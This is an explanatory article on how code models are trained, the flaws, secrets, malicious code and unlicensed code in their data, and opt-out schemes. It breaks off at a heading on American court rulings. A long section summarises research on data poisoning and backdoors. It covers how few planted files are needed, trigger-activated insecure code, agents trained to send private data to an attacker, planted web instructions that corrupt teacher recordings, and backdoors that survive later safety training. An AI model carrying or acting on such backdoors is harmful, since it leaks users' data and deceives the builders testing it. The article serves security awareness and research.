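# Responsible data sourcing and security awareness for builders of code models

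## What are code models trained on, and what can go wrong?

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or edits software. Programmers use code models in their editors, where suggestions appear as they type, and increasingly as coding agents, which can also run commands, edit files and install packages. Builders train these models on very large collections of code and text. Much of the code comes from public repositories, where programmers store and share a project's files online, and no one has read more than a small fraction of it. Responsible data sourcing means choosing, checking and documenting that code before training a model on it. Security awareness means that builders and users know the data, the model or a suggestion may contain a flaw, and look for it.

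### From a repository to a training set

Suppose a student writes a Python script to look up customers in a database, then publishes the script on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The script contains the database password. It builds its query by pasting in whatever the user types, so a hostile user can insert their own commands. The student never added a licence. The student's only decision as the repository's owner was to make the file public.

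A dataset curator makes the next decisions, gathering code and turning it into a training set, the collection from which a model learns. In 2026 the AI company Hugging Face released The Stack v3, which it describes as the largest open dataset of source code, and documented how it was made. Its crawler took a snapshot of 224 million GitHub repositories, containing 43.9 billion files, as they stood in August 2025. Much of this code comes from modest projects like the student's script. The first three repositories in the dataset's preview are a weekend training project, a practice navigation bar and a music survey, and none of them has a star, GitHub's public mark of approval.

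Hugging Face then filtered the crawl. It removed files under licences that restrict reuse and kept files with no licence or a permissive one, which allows reuse with few conditions. It deduplicated the files by grouping near-identical ones and keeping one from each group. It dropped files that looked unlike useful code, such as those with very long lines or hardly any letters. Finally, it ran a detection model over the remaining text and replaced the emails, keys, names, passwords and IP addresses it found with placeholders. This left 15.9 terabytes, about a seventh of the raw corpus.

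*UltraData-Code* (2026) lists much the same steps as common practice in existing code datasets. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, the makers of the Python dataset CodeParrot discarded nearly 70% of their raw data, mostly through deduplication. But none of the steps Hugging Face lists tests whether a file is safe to run or imitate, so they would leave the dangerous query in the data, though they would probably remove the student's password.

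A curator's work continues after a dataset is released. The Turing Way, a handbook on open research, describes how BigCode, the collaboration behind the first versions of The Stack, planned to update the dataset about every three months. Each update would remove code whose owners had objected and files flagged as malicious, wrongly licensed or containing personal data. An update cannot change copies that people have already downloaded or models already trained on the data.

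### From a training set to a suggestion

The model builder then begins pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection. The result is a base model. Some builders also curate their own data. *Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a pipeline that starts from raw GitHub and web data, removes duplicates, filters for quality and feeds two pretraining phases. The first phase uses single files and code-related web pages. The second adds material such as commits, the recorded changes that programmers make to a project.

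Many builders now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and the final tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one such stage at the chip company NVIDIA in unusual detail. About 41% of the training mixture came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and the discussion around them. Another 20% was whole repositories, and 20% repeated material from pretraining. Another 10% was recordings of coding agents at work, with over a million runs and some 30 million calls to tools such as a command line or a file editor.

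That tenth, the agent recordings, made a considerable difference in an early experiment. After fine-tuning, the base model solved 59.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. Midtraining without the recordings raised the figure to 60.5%, and adding them raised it to 63.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise, but it has since more than doubled its collection of recordings. Builders therefore have a reason to collect more of them. Unlike a student's script, a recording contains commands that another model wrote, often inside someone else's repository, and no repository owner published the result as a piece of work.

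Developers next fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset of examples that show how to respond to requests. These examples, too, may be machine-generated. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned on about 430,000 agent runs, most of them generated by GLM-5.2, another developer's model. In a last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts programming tasks, and the training software adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

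The builder then releases the model, either as a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and change. A team may fine-tune the model on its own code and put it in an editor. When a developer asks for a customer lookup, the model generates a few lines that may resemble the student's query, and the developer accepts, edits or rejects them.

If a developer accepts a model's code and publishes the project, the next crawl can collect that code. The education company DeepLearning.AI notes in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* that a 2025 crawl of GitHub already includes substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped write. Model output can also become training data without being published. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on what users of its personal Copilot plans type and receive, unless they opt out, according to its *Updates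 to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains on live user sessions and produces a new version of its model every five hours.

### Who does what

In practice, the same person can hold several roles at once in publishing code, filtering it, training a model on it, tuning the model and using it. A developer who uses a personal Copilot plan on a public project is a user, a repository owner and, unless they opt out, a source of training data. If the code belongs to an employer, the developer may be passing on code they have no right to share. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval.

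Companies also combine roles. Cursor built the model described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large, mostly code dataset, then applied reinforcement learning in a copy of its own editing environment. Cursor is an adapting team that curates data on a builder's scale, but its model also inherits whatever Kimi K2.5 learned from a training set that Cursor did not assemble.

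Builders normally adapt an existing model, mainly because of cost. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes building a large model from scratch as highly complex and resource-intensive. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba has released more than 460 open models in its Qwen family and counts over 300,000 derivatives of them. An August 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, put the number of derivatives on Hugging Face's own platform at 151,448, which is still more than 300 for each original.

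Those are counts of all kinds of models, not of teams or code models specifically, and many derivatives involve no new training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One IBM language model had 146 descendants across five generations. Only five of its eighteen direct descendants were fine-tuned versions; the rest were quantized copies, which store the same parameters less precisely to save memory. The evidence that most teams adapt existing models is therefore indirect, though it is hard to interpret any other way. For most teams, responsible sourcing starts with someone else's model and whatever its builder chose to disclose about its data.

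### Four problems with the data

Malicious code is code written to do harm, such as a program that steals saved passwords. It reaches training sets because people store it in public repositories like any other software. BigCode removed an initial batch of flagged malicious files from version 1.2 of The Stack and noted that the batch was not exhaustive. Three years later, Hugging Face still warns that The Stack v3 may contain malicious code.

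In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places examples in a training set to change what the model does. A small number can be enough, and the files need not look harmful. For example, an attacker might publish many ordinary-looking scripts that all use the same weak encryption setting, hoping that the model will tend to use it too. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor might write sound login code in every test but leave out the password check whenever a certain phrase appears in a comment at the top of the file. Testers who do not know the phrase are unlikely to notice the backdoor. Outside material enters at nearly every stage of development, so an attacker can get in through public repositories, shared fine-tuning datasets, recorded agent runs,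 downloaded models and user sessions.

Code that is insecure by accident, like the student's query, is probably far more common, since it takes only a mistake and no attacker. Public code contains plenty of ordinary programming errors. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), a study of whether code models favour the bugs or the fixes in their training data, draws on 16,899 pairs of a one-line bug and its repair from open-source Java projects. Few of these bugs may be security flaws, but they show how training data can contain both the wrong and the right version of a line. One defence is static analysis, the automatic checking of code for flaws without running it. A good tool would flag the student's query, because pasting user input into a database command is a well-known pattern. It is much less likely to detect a missing permission check, because the flaw is an omission.

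Secrets and personal data can be a problem even when the code is good. The student's password is harmful only because strangers can read it, and a model may repeat it. Hugging Face warns, in its notes to the unfiltered corpus behind *The Stack v3*, that the files may contain emails, credentials and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), and leaves their removal to whoever uses the data. Singhal and colleagues were stricter with their repository data. They dropped every repository in which they found keys to servers or cloud accounts, and blanked out the less sensitive keys that app developers often ship to users.

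The remaining problem is code used without permission. A contributor to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, complained in the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* that the dataset included all the project's repositories. The contributor had not consented but could not opt out, because only someone with authority over the organisation's account could file the request. Another member asked why anyone would object after contributing under the MIT licence, which lets anybody reuse the code. The curator has a weaker case for using the student's script, which has no licence. DeepLearning.AI notes that the public has no right to reuse a file without one.

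It helps to treat the four problems separately, because a remedy for one does little for the others. A licence filter will pass malware that carries a permissive licence. Blanking out a password does not repair the insecure query beside it, and a file with no flaws or secrets may still belong to someone who never agreed to its use. The student's script has three of the four problems, and Hugging Face's filters address one.

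### Records, marks and layered defence

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed it and how. For each file in The Stack v3, Hugging Face gives the repository, the exact version of the project and any licence it detected, so a later user can trace a suspect file to its source. It also identifies each file by a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. A team that downloads a dataset or model can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. A file can pass both checks and still be harmful, because a builder can sign a poisoned model without knowing it is poisoned.

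Because each of these checks has gaps, security engineers use layered defence, combining several checks so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three checks each miss one flawed file in five. If their misses are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of flawed files get past all three. If all three look for the same patterns and miss the same files, 20% still get through, and the second and third checks add work without catching anything more. Real checks fall somewhere in between, so having different kinds of checks matters more than having many of them.

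A scanner can remove the password from the student's script before training. Static analysis can flag the query in the training set, or later, when a model suggests a similar one to a developer. A colleague who reviews the change may ask why user input goes straight into a database command. If everyone misses it, a database account that can only read a single table limits what an intruder can do.

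## How much bad code does it take to change what a model writes?

A single flawed file, such as the student's script, is unlikely to change a model that learns from billions of others. Researchers study how many it takes by training models on known amounts of bad code and testing the output. In several experiments, a few hundred deliberately planted examples created a backdoor, and in the largest of these the number needed hardly changed as the training set grew. For accidental flaws, the share of flawed code matters more than the number of flawed examples. In one large study, about 5% of the training functions had a flaw, and so did about 6% of the functions the model wrote.

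### The first experiments

In an early demonstration, *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues trained two code-completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters, and the other used Pythia, an older design that had supplied suggestions in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor. For each of three insecure habits, the team added at least 800 poisoned files to the training data. One habit was choosing ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical output, which leaves patterns visible to an eavesdropper.

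The GPT-2 model never ranked ECB as its first suggestion before the poisoning and always did afterwards. An outdated protocol for secure connections rose from 2.2% of first suggestions to 90.5%, and a weak setting for password-based encryption rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia was harder to poison. The outdated protocol reached 39.5% of its first suggestions, and ECB never came first. Neither model became less accurate on ordinary completions, so a builder who tested only those would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

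Schuster and colleagues note that only 2% of the 2,800 repositories, or about 56, contained code that chose an encryption mode for AES, the standard cipher. The 800 poisoned files may well have outnumbered the genuine examples. An attacker who wants to change how a model writes one kind of code competes only with the existing examples of that kind, which can be a tiny part of the training data.

In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues tested a newer model, a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They counted an attack as successful when at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure code, a looser test than requiring that code to rank first. Averaged over four kinds of flaw, an attack modelled on the 2021 work succeeded on 41.88% of the test prompts. TrojanPuzzle,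 a variant designed to be harder to filter out, succeeded on 20.42%. With fifty suggestions per prompt, the success rates rose to 56.88% and 38.54%.

Poisoning did not cause all of the insecure suggestions. Before any poisoning, CodeGen already produced one of the four flaws within ten suggestions on 12.5% of the relevant prompts. The flaw that was hardest to teach the model was also the rarest in ordinary code, with seven occurrences in 18,310 repositories compared with 504 for one of the easier flaws. Aghakhani and colleagues suspect that this rarity explains the difference. If they are right, it is easier to reinforce a flaw the model has already learned than to teach it a new one. The 160 files in the simpler attack were copies of only ten originals, so deduplicating the data after the poisoned files were added would have removed most of them.

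A third early study, *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo and colleagues, 2024), varied the share of vulnerable functions in the fine-tuning data. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), which shares three researchers with that study, reports that the rate of vulnerable output grew faster than the rate of vulnerable input. The training sets held fewer than 700 functions, so even a handful of bad ones made up a noticeable share. The experiment represents fine-tuning on a small dataset fairly well, but we can learn little from it about pretraining.

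### Why a count matters more than a percentage

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe. Suppose a backdoor needs 0.1% of the data, the share Zhang and colleagues used in a 2024 pretraining experiment. An attacker would then need about 7,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each for a model trained on 12 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), and about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion. Attacks would get harder as training data grew, and would eventually become impractical.

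Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

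The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt and write normally otherwise. To test this, the team gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the outputs. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after similar numbers of poisoned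 documents.

Smaller follow-up experiments showed the same pattern. The team taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model (unrelated to the 2021 autocompleter of the same name) to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, and the same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

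If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the data, scale helps the attacker. A builder who doubles the size of a crawl takes in repositories from more strangers, any of whom could supply the 250 documents, and has twice as much material to check. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned files protects well against an attacker who must supply 155,000 of them, since only 1,550 get through. An attacker who needs only 250 to get through would have to supply 25,000, which is a real obstacle but one that no longer grows with the model.

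The result's most important limit for code models is that the pretraining backdoors made models produce gibberish or German, not vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. It might, because a model has to learn something more exact to write a working login function with one check missing than to produce gibberish. The largest model in the study had only 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5, the model underneath Cursor's Composer 2, has about a trillion. The figure of 250 counts only documents that reached the training run, and an attacker who publishes 250 files on GitHub will lose some of them to the crawler, the licence filter and deduplication.

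### The claim about twenty samples

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower number. According to its abstract, poisoning 20 of 454,451 samples, or 0.004%, "successfully implants backdoors". The version presented at the software engineering conference ASE 2025, *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, makes the same claim. The results section reports a much weaker effect than the abstract suggests.

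The models in this study read a Java function and wrote a short English description of it. When the trigger was present, a backdoored model gave the attacker's sentence instead of a true description. This could do real harm if a reviewer relied on the description to approve a change. But describing code is probably easier to corrupt than suggesting code, because the model only has to repeat one fixed sentence.

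Wang and colleagues put 20 poisoned samples into training sets of different sizes and tried three types of trigger on three small models. In sets of 100,000 to 300,000 samples, the simplest trigger worked more than 70% of the time on CodeT5 and more than 60% on its successor, CodeT5+, but never on PLBART. With the full set of 454,451 samples, they tested only the two CodeT5 models. One combination of model and trigger worked 14.1% of the time, and the other five worked less than 3% of the time.

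The training settings also made the attack easier. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training samples, and these experiments used a batch size of one, so each poisoned sample caused its own adjustment. In a separate test with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of one to under 5% at 32. Aghakhani and colleagues used batches of 96. Wang and colleagues defend the small batch as realistic for developers with limited memory. That may be true of a small team fine-tuning on one graphics card, but not of a company pretraining a large model.

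Even so, the study supports a version of the near-constant result, in which the number of poisoned samples needed grows far more slowly than the training set. In a set of 10,000 samples, nine poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 80% in almost every combination. In a set of 300,000, twenty still worked well for some triggers. The collapse in success rate between 300,000 and 454,451 samples suggests that more clean data can still stop an attack when the attacker has barely enough poisoned samples.

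### Newer code models and agents

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack that makes code models write vulnerable code. The formatting style of code a developer has already written triggers the backdoor, so the attacker never needs to alter the developer's prompt. They tested the attack on larger and more recent models than the early studies did. When the style was present, a poisoned 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of cases. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

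In this scenario the attacker fine-tunes the whole model and then publishes it as a helpful download. The attacker controlled every step of the training, and the fine-tuning sets held between 13,638 and 32,706 samples for each type of flaw, so the result does not mean that a few hundred files can do the same. Tran and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on vulnerable code from open-source projects had not worked, because the code was too low in quality and too varied. The study shows how precise a backdoor in a modern code model can be, but not how little poisoned code a public crawl would need to contain to produce one.

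In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how small amounts of poisoned data affect agents. They fine-tuned models on recordings of agents at work, much as NVIDIA did in the midtraining described earlier. Their agents handled simulated customer service for a shop or navigated websites. A backdoor planted in the data made an agent send private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

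In the customer-service test, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 recordings. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned recordings and worked 1.02% of the time with 80. With 100, or 2.5% of the data, it worked 97.13% of the time. For web browsing, with about 45,000 training samples, the backdoor first had any effect at 225 poisoned samples, and at 454 it worked 99.1% of the time. Such a steep rise makes poisoning harder to notice early, because a model can look clean at one level of contamination and be almost completely compromised at a slightly higher one.

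Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned recordings, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker with no access to the dataset. Builders often record a strong model, the teacher, working in a real environment, then train a smaller model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can plant instructions there. If the teacher follows them, the recording of that mistake becomes training data. When 5% of the customer-service recordings were contaminated this way, the trained agent leaked data every time it encountered the planted text. In the web test, with 2.3% contaminated, it leaked data 91.65% of the time.

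Without the contaminated training, the same planted text still fooled the agent 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web, so training accounted for most of the effect but not all of it. The poisoned customer-service agent also completed 44% of its tasks, compared with 23% for the model before fine-tuning, so a builder comparing those two rates would have seen only an improvement.

None of these agents wrote software, but coding agents learn from similar recordings, and the tools and repositories they use contain text from strangers. In principle, bad data could reach them the same way. No one has yet measured how many bad recordings it would take. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA trained on more than a million recordings, but if the number of bad recordings matters more than their share of the data, a collection that large offers little protection.

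Across all the experiments in which an attacker only added data, successful attacks used from 9 to 800 or somewhat more poisoned examples. Those examples made up between 0.00016% and 2.5% of the training data, a more than 15,000-fold range. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and most teams did not look for the smallest amount that would work. It still suggests that builders should ask how many files an outsider could get into the training set before asking what percentage of it those files would be.

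### Does later training remove a backdoor?

The stages after pretraining usually include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. These later stages may not remove the effects of bad code in the pretraining data.

More training on clean data sometimes helps. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training, but the team had only three cases to compare, so they declined to draw a general rule.

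Backdoors were harder to remove from agents. Boisvert and colleagues took models whose training data had been a quarter or half poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks. They also tried reinforcement learning on a model trained with 5% poisoned data. After three rounds on 200 clean tasks, the agent's task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

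The likely reason is that the clean tasks never contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the agent never leaked anything, so there was no bad behaviour to discourage. Even with the trigger present, an agent could leak a customer's details, complete the order and still be rewarded, because the training software rewarded it for finishing its work.

Souly and colleagues did not test safety training, and they describe earlier findings on it as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors from pretraining appeared to survive two common forms of later training, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, though these backdoors were not inserted during pretraining.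 Tran and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* as showing that a backdoor tied to a phrase about the current year can outlast instruction tuning and training against deliberately difficult prompts.

Some backdoors survive safety training. It is still unknown whether one planted through a few hundred pretraining documents would survive everything a commercial code model goes through, because none of these experiments followed one from start to finish. For a team that adapts someone else's model, the agent results are the closest match, and they give little reason to expect that fine-tuning on clean code will repair a compromised model. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the same danger for code encoders, models that developers fine-tune for particular tasks.

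### Flaws that nobody planted

Ordinary bad code has no secret trigger. The student's query sits in the training set alongside many safer ways of writing the same thing, and the model learns from all of them. This is probably why the share of bad code matters here in a way it does not for a backdoor, whose trigger appears almost nowhere else and so has no competing examples.

Improta and colleagues collected 4.4 million Python functions, each with a description, from an earlier version of The Stack and scanned them with Semgrep, a static analysis tool. Semgrep found at least one flaw in 219,723 functions, or 4.98%, and a further 0.84% contained syntax errors. The team then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, an open-weight model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the whole collection and asked it to write 551,641 functions from their descriptions. Semgrep found flaws in 5.85% of the functions it wrote.

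Most of these flaws would not interest an attacker. Just over half of those in the training data were bad practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Only a fifth of the flawed functions, or about 1% of the training set, had a security problem. SQL injection, the weakness in the student's query, was among the most common security problems.

The share of flawed code also depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. An earlier study by Siddiq and colleagues found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions in three smaller datasets. Improta and colleagues attribute the gap to that study's tool, which counted long lines and bad indentation. They had automatically reformatted their own functions before scanning them, so their scan could not find these problems.

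The team next removed every function that Semgrep had flagged, about 257,000, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. Both copies then wrote the same functions. The table compares both copies with the original model. Its figures for security flaws are the total number of flaws multiplied by the share that the study classed as security problems.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all the data | Fine-tuned on the cleaned data |
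|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flaw | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Flaws of all kinds | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security flaws | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |
| Problems solved in HumanEval, a programming test | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning reduced the share of flawed functions by more than half, with no measurable loss in performance. The one-point difference on HumanEval is well within chance. In one example, the models were given a description of a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number. The model trained on all the data used MD5, which is no longer secure, while the model trained on the cleaned data used the secure algorithm SHA-256.

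Security flaws fell by about 45%, less than the headline 69% drop in flaws of all kinds. The study does not explain the difference. The model may have learned insecure coding patterns during pretraining, on 2 trillion tokens that the team could not inspect, and one pass over cleaner examples may not have been enough to replace them. The original model's flaw rate of 7.09% is consistent with that explanation, but it could also be because the model had not yet adapted to the task.

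A model also does not simply copy the flaws it has seen. Maintainability problems, such as a condition whose two branches do the same thing, affected about 20% of the flawed training functions but made up 65% of the flaws in the code the model wrote after training on the full, unfiltered dataset. Some of these mistakes are rare in human code. Filtering the training data cannot remove an error that the model introduces, although in this experiment the number of such errors also fell sharply after filtering.

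The study covers one small model, one programming language and one dataset, and the team used the same tool, Semgrep, both to clean the data and to judge the results. Two of the researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and found 97.75% correct, so false alarms were rare, but missed flaws could be a problem. If Semgrep cannot recognise a missing permission check, for example, functions with that flaw stayed in the cleaned training set, and the model could reproduce the flaw without affecting its score. The drop to 2.16% shows that cleaning works for the flaws a tool can detect. Finding out whether the rest of the code became any safer would require checking it with a different tool or reading a sample by hand.

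## Whose code may be used for training?

A builder who has removed every flawed function may still be training on code whose owner objects. Copyright protects code as soon as someone writes it, so a builder needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception. Curators of open datasets check the licences attached to projects for permission, but the software that detects those licences makes a fair number of mistakes. The legal exceptions differ between the United States and Europe. The best-known American lawsuit about code has not yet settled whether training on code without permission is lawful.

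### What each kind of licence allows

| Licence | Examples | What others may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 | Use, change and sell the code, even inside a closed product | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Weak copyleft | LGPL, MPL | Much the same | Share changes to the original files or library under the same licence |
| Strong copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Use, change and sell the code | Release the source of any distributed program built on it under the same licence |
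| None | The student's script | Read it, and copy it within GitHub | Get the owner's permission for anything more, or rely on a legal exception |

The script in the last row is publicly visible but not free to use. By making it public, the student accepted GitHub's terms, which let other users view and fork it (make their own copy on the site). The student gave nobody else permission to copy it into a dataset.

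Permissive licences also carry conditions. One of the most common is attribution, which requires a copy of the code to include the author's name and the licence. A code model that reproduces a long passage from an MIT-licensed project normally omits both, so training only on permissively licensed code resolves fewer licensing problems than many builders assume. For copyleft code, it is unsettled whether a trained model, or the code it writes, counts as a work built on the original. If it does, the builder might have to release the model under the same licence.

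### How software reads licences, and how it fails

Nobody can read the licences of millions of repositories by hand. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode automated the work for the second version of its dataset. BigCode first looked for licences in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, and found none for 96.93% of repositories. In those repositories, it searched for files likely to contain or mention a licence, such as LICENSE or README, and ran the licence detector ScanCode on them. It then applied each licence ScanCode found to all the files in the same part of the repository.

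Filtering code by its repository's detected licence suits a project with one author and one licence, but it goes wrong when people copy files. For example, a developer might take a file from a GPL project, delete the notice at the top and publish the file in a repository with an MIT licence. The detector finds only the MIT licence. If the curator then drops the original for being copyleft, the mislabelled copy stays in the dataset.

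In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets* (2024), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues compared 514 million files from existing training sets with a collection of strong copyleft code and found 38 million exact duplicates, about 7%. Every dataset they examined had licence inconsistencies, although the curators had selected the code by repository licence. The 7% is hard to interpret, because a GPL project can lawfully include an MIT file, and a match does not show who copied from whom. The comments at the top of files are stronger evidence. Of 171 million such comments, 16 million named a strong copyleft licence and another 11 million discouraged copying without naming any licence. Curators could have found these comments by scanning each file as well as each repository.

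That would not help with the file whose notice someone deleted. To find its origin, a curator has to compare it with the history of other projects. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) did this for The Stack v2 in *Cracks in The Stack*, and found that the dataset included code without a permissive licence because its origin had been wrongly identified.

Detectors can also mislabel projects that contain code under several licences. Many projects keep other people's libraries in a subfolder, each with its own terms, and if the detector misses a library's licence file, the library is labelled with the surrounding project's licence. If a README lists the licences of the tools a project depends on, a detector can mistake one of them for the project's own. Detectors also have to tolerate small differences in wording, so if an owner copies the MIT licence and adds a sentence forbidding machine learning,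 the project may still be labelled "MIT".

Even with a perfect licence detector, someone would have to decide which licences to accept. BigCode counted three weak copyleft licences as permissive in the first release of The Stack, then removed them in version 1.1 and extended its list of accepted licences to 193.

### How BigCode asked owners

BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow led, went further than most builders in giving owners a say. Its first dataset, from 2022, included only code with a permissive licence. The Stack v2, which it used to train the StarCoder2 models, also included files with no licence but left out copyleft code, partly because Lozhkov and colleagues were unsure how its developers felt about its use in training and partly because there was relatively little of it.

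BigCode's rules produced an odd result from an owner's point of view. They excluded GPL code, whose developers had given everyone permission to reuse it on certain terms, but included the student's script, even though the student had given no such permission. Hugging Face's filters for The Stack v3 produce the same result.

BigCode let owners who objected opt out. Anyone can use its search tool, "Am I in The Stack?", to check which of a GitHub user's repositories are in the dataset. The owner can then ask for their removal by filing a request from that GitHub account, which shows that the request is genuine. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced its plans on the social network X and gave owners until 20 November 2023 to opt out. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These repositories held 22,066 files, compared with more than three billion files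 in The Stack v2.

The number of requests may be this small because few owners objected or because few knew about the dataset. Lack of awareness probably explains more of it, since an owner had to hear about the dataset, find the tool and file a request before the deadline. BigCode did not contact owners individually, so it is impossible to tell from the number alone how much each reason contributed.

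The code in The Stack v2 came through Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code that the French research institute Inria started. In October 2023 the archive set out conditions for anyone who trains language models on its collection. Builders must release the resulting model under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use it. They must identify exactly which files they took, for example by publishing the archive's identifier for each. Where possible, they should let authors exclude their code before training starts. This third condition depends on the second, because owners cannot ask for the removal of a file without knowing it is there. The conditions apply only to builders who use the archive, and not to a company that crawls GitHub itself.

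### Opt-out or opt-in?

Under an opt-out system the builder uses the code unless the owner objects. Under opt-in, the builder waits for the owner to agree.

One argument for opt-in is that it makes the builder responsible for asking permission. The builder knows what it is collecting and why, while a student who wrote a script may not have thought about it for years. Opt-in also avoids removal requests that come too late, and it gives the builder a contact for each file in case one turns out to be faulty.

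The case for opt-out is mostly practical. Many repositories are abandoned, and their owners no longer answer messages. A large project can have hundreds of contributors, each of whom may hold copyright in part of it. A dataset limited to code whose owners had explicitly agreed would be much smaller and would lean towards active, well-run projects. Opt-in could also favour the largest companies. GitHub can get its users' agreement by changing its terms of service, which an academic group cannot do.

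Whether an opt-out is enough depends on the licence. An owner who chose the MIT licence has already agreed to very broad reuse, so an opt-out is a reasonable courtesy to people who did not foresee language models. If code has no licence, its owner has not agreed to any reuse, and an opt-out treats silence as consent. A model can still perform well without unlicensed code. BigCode trained the original StarCoder in 2023 on a dataset of permissively licensed code, and the model matched or beat the OpenAI model behind early versions of Copilot. That comparison is old and does not show how much performance a current model would lose.

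### What American courts have decided

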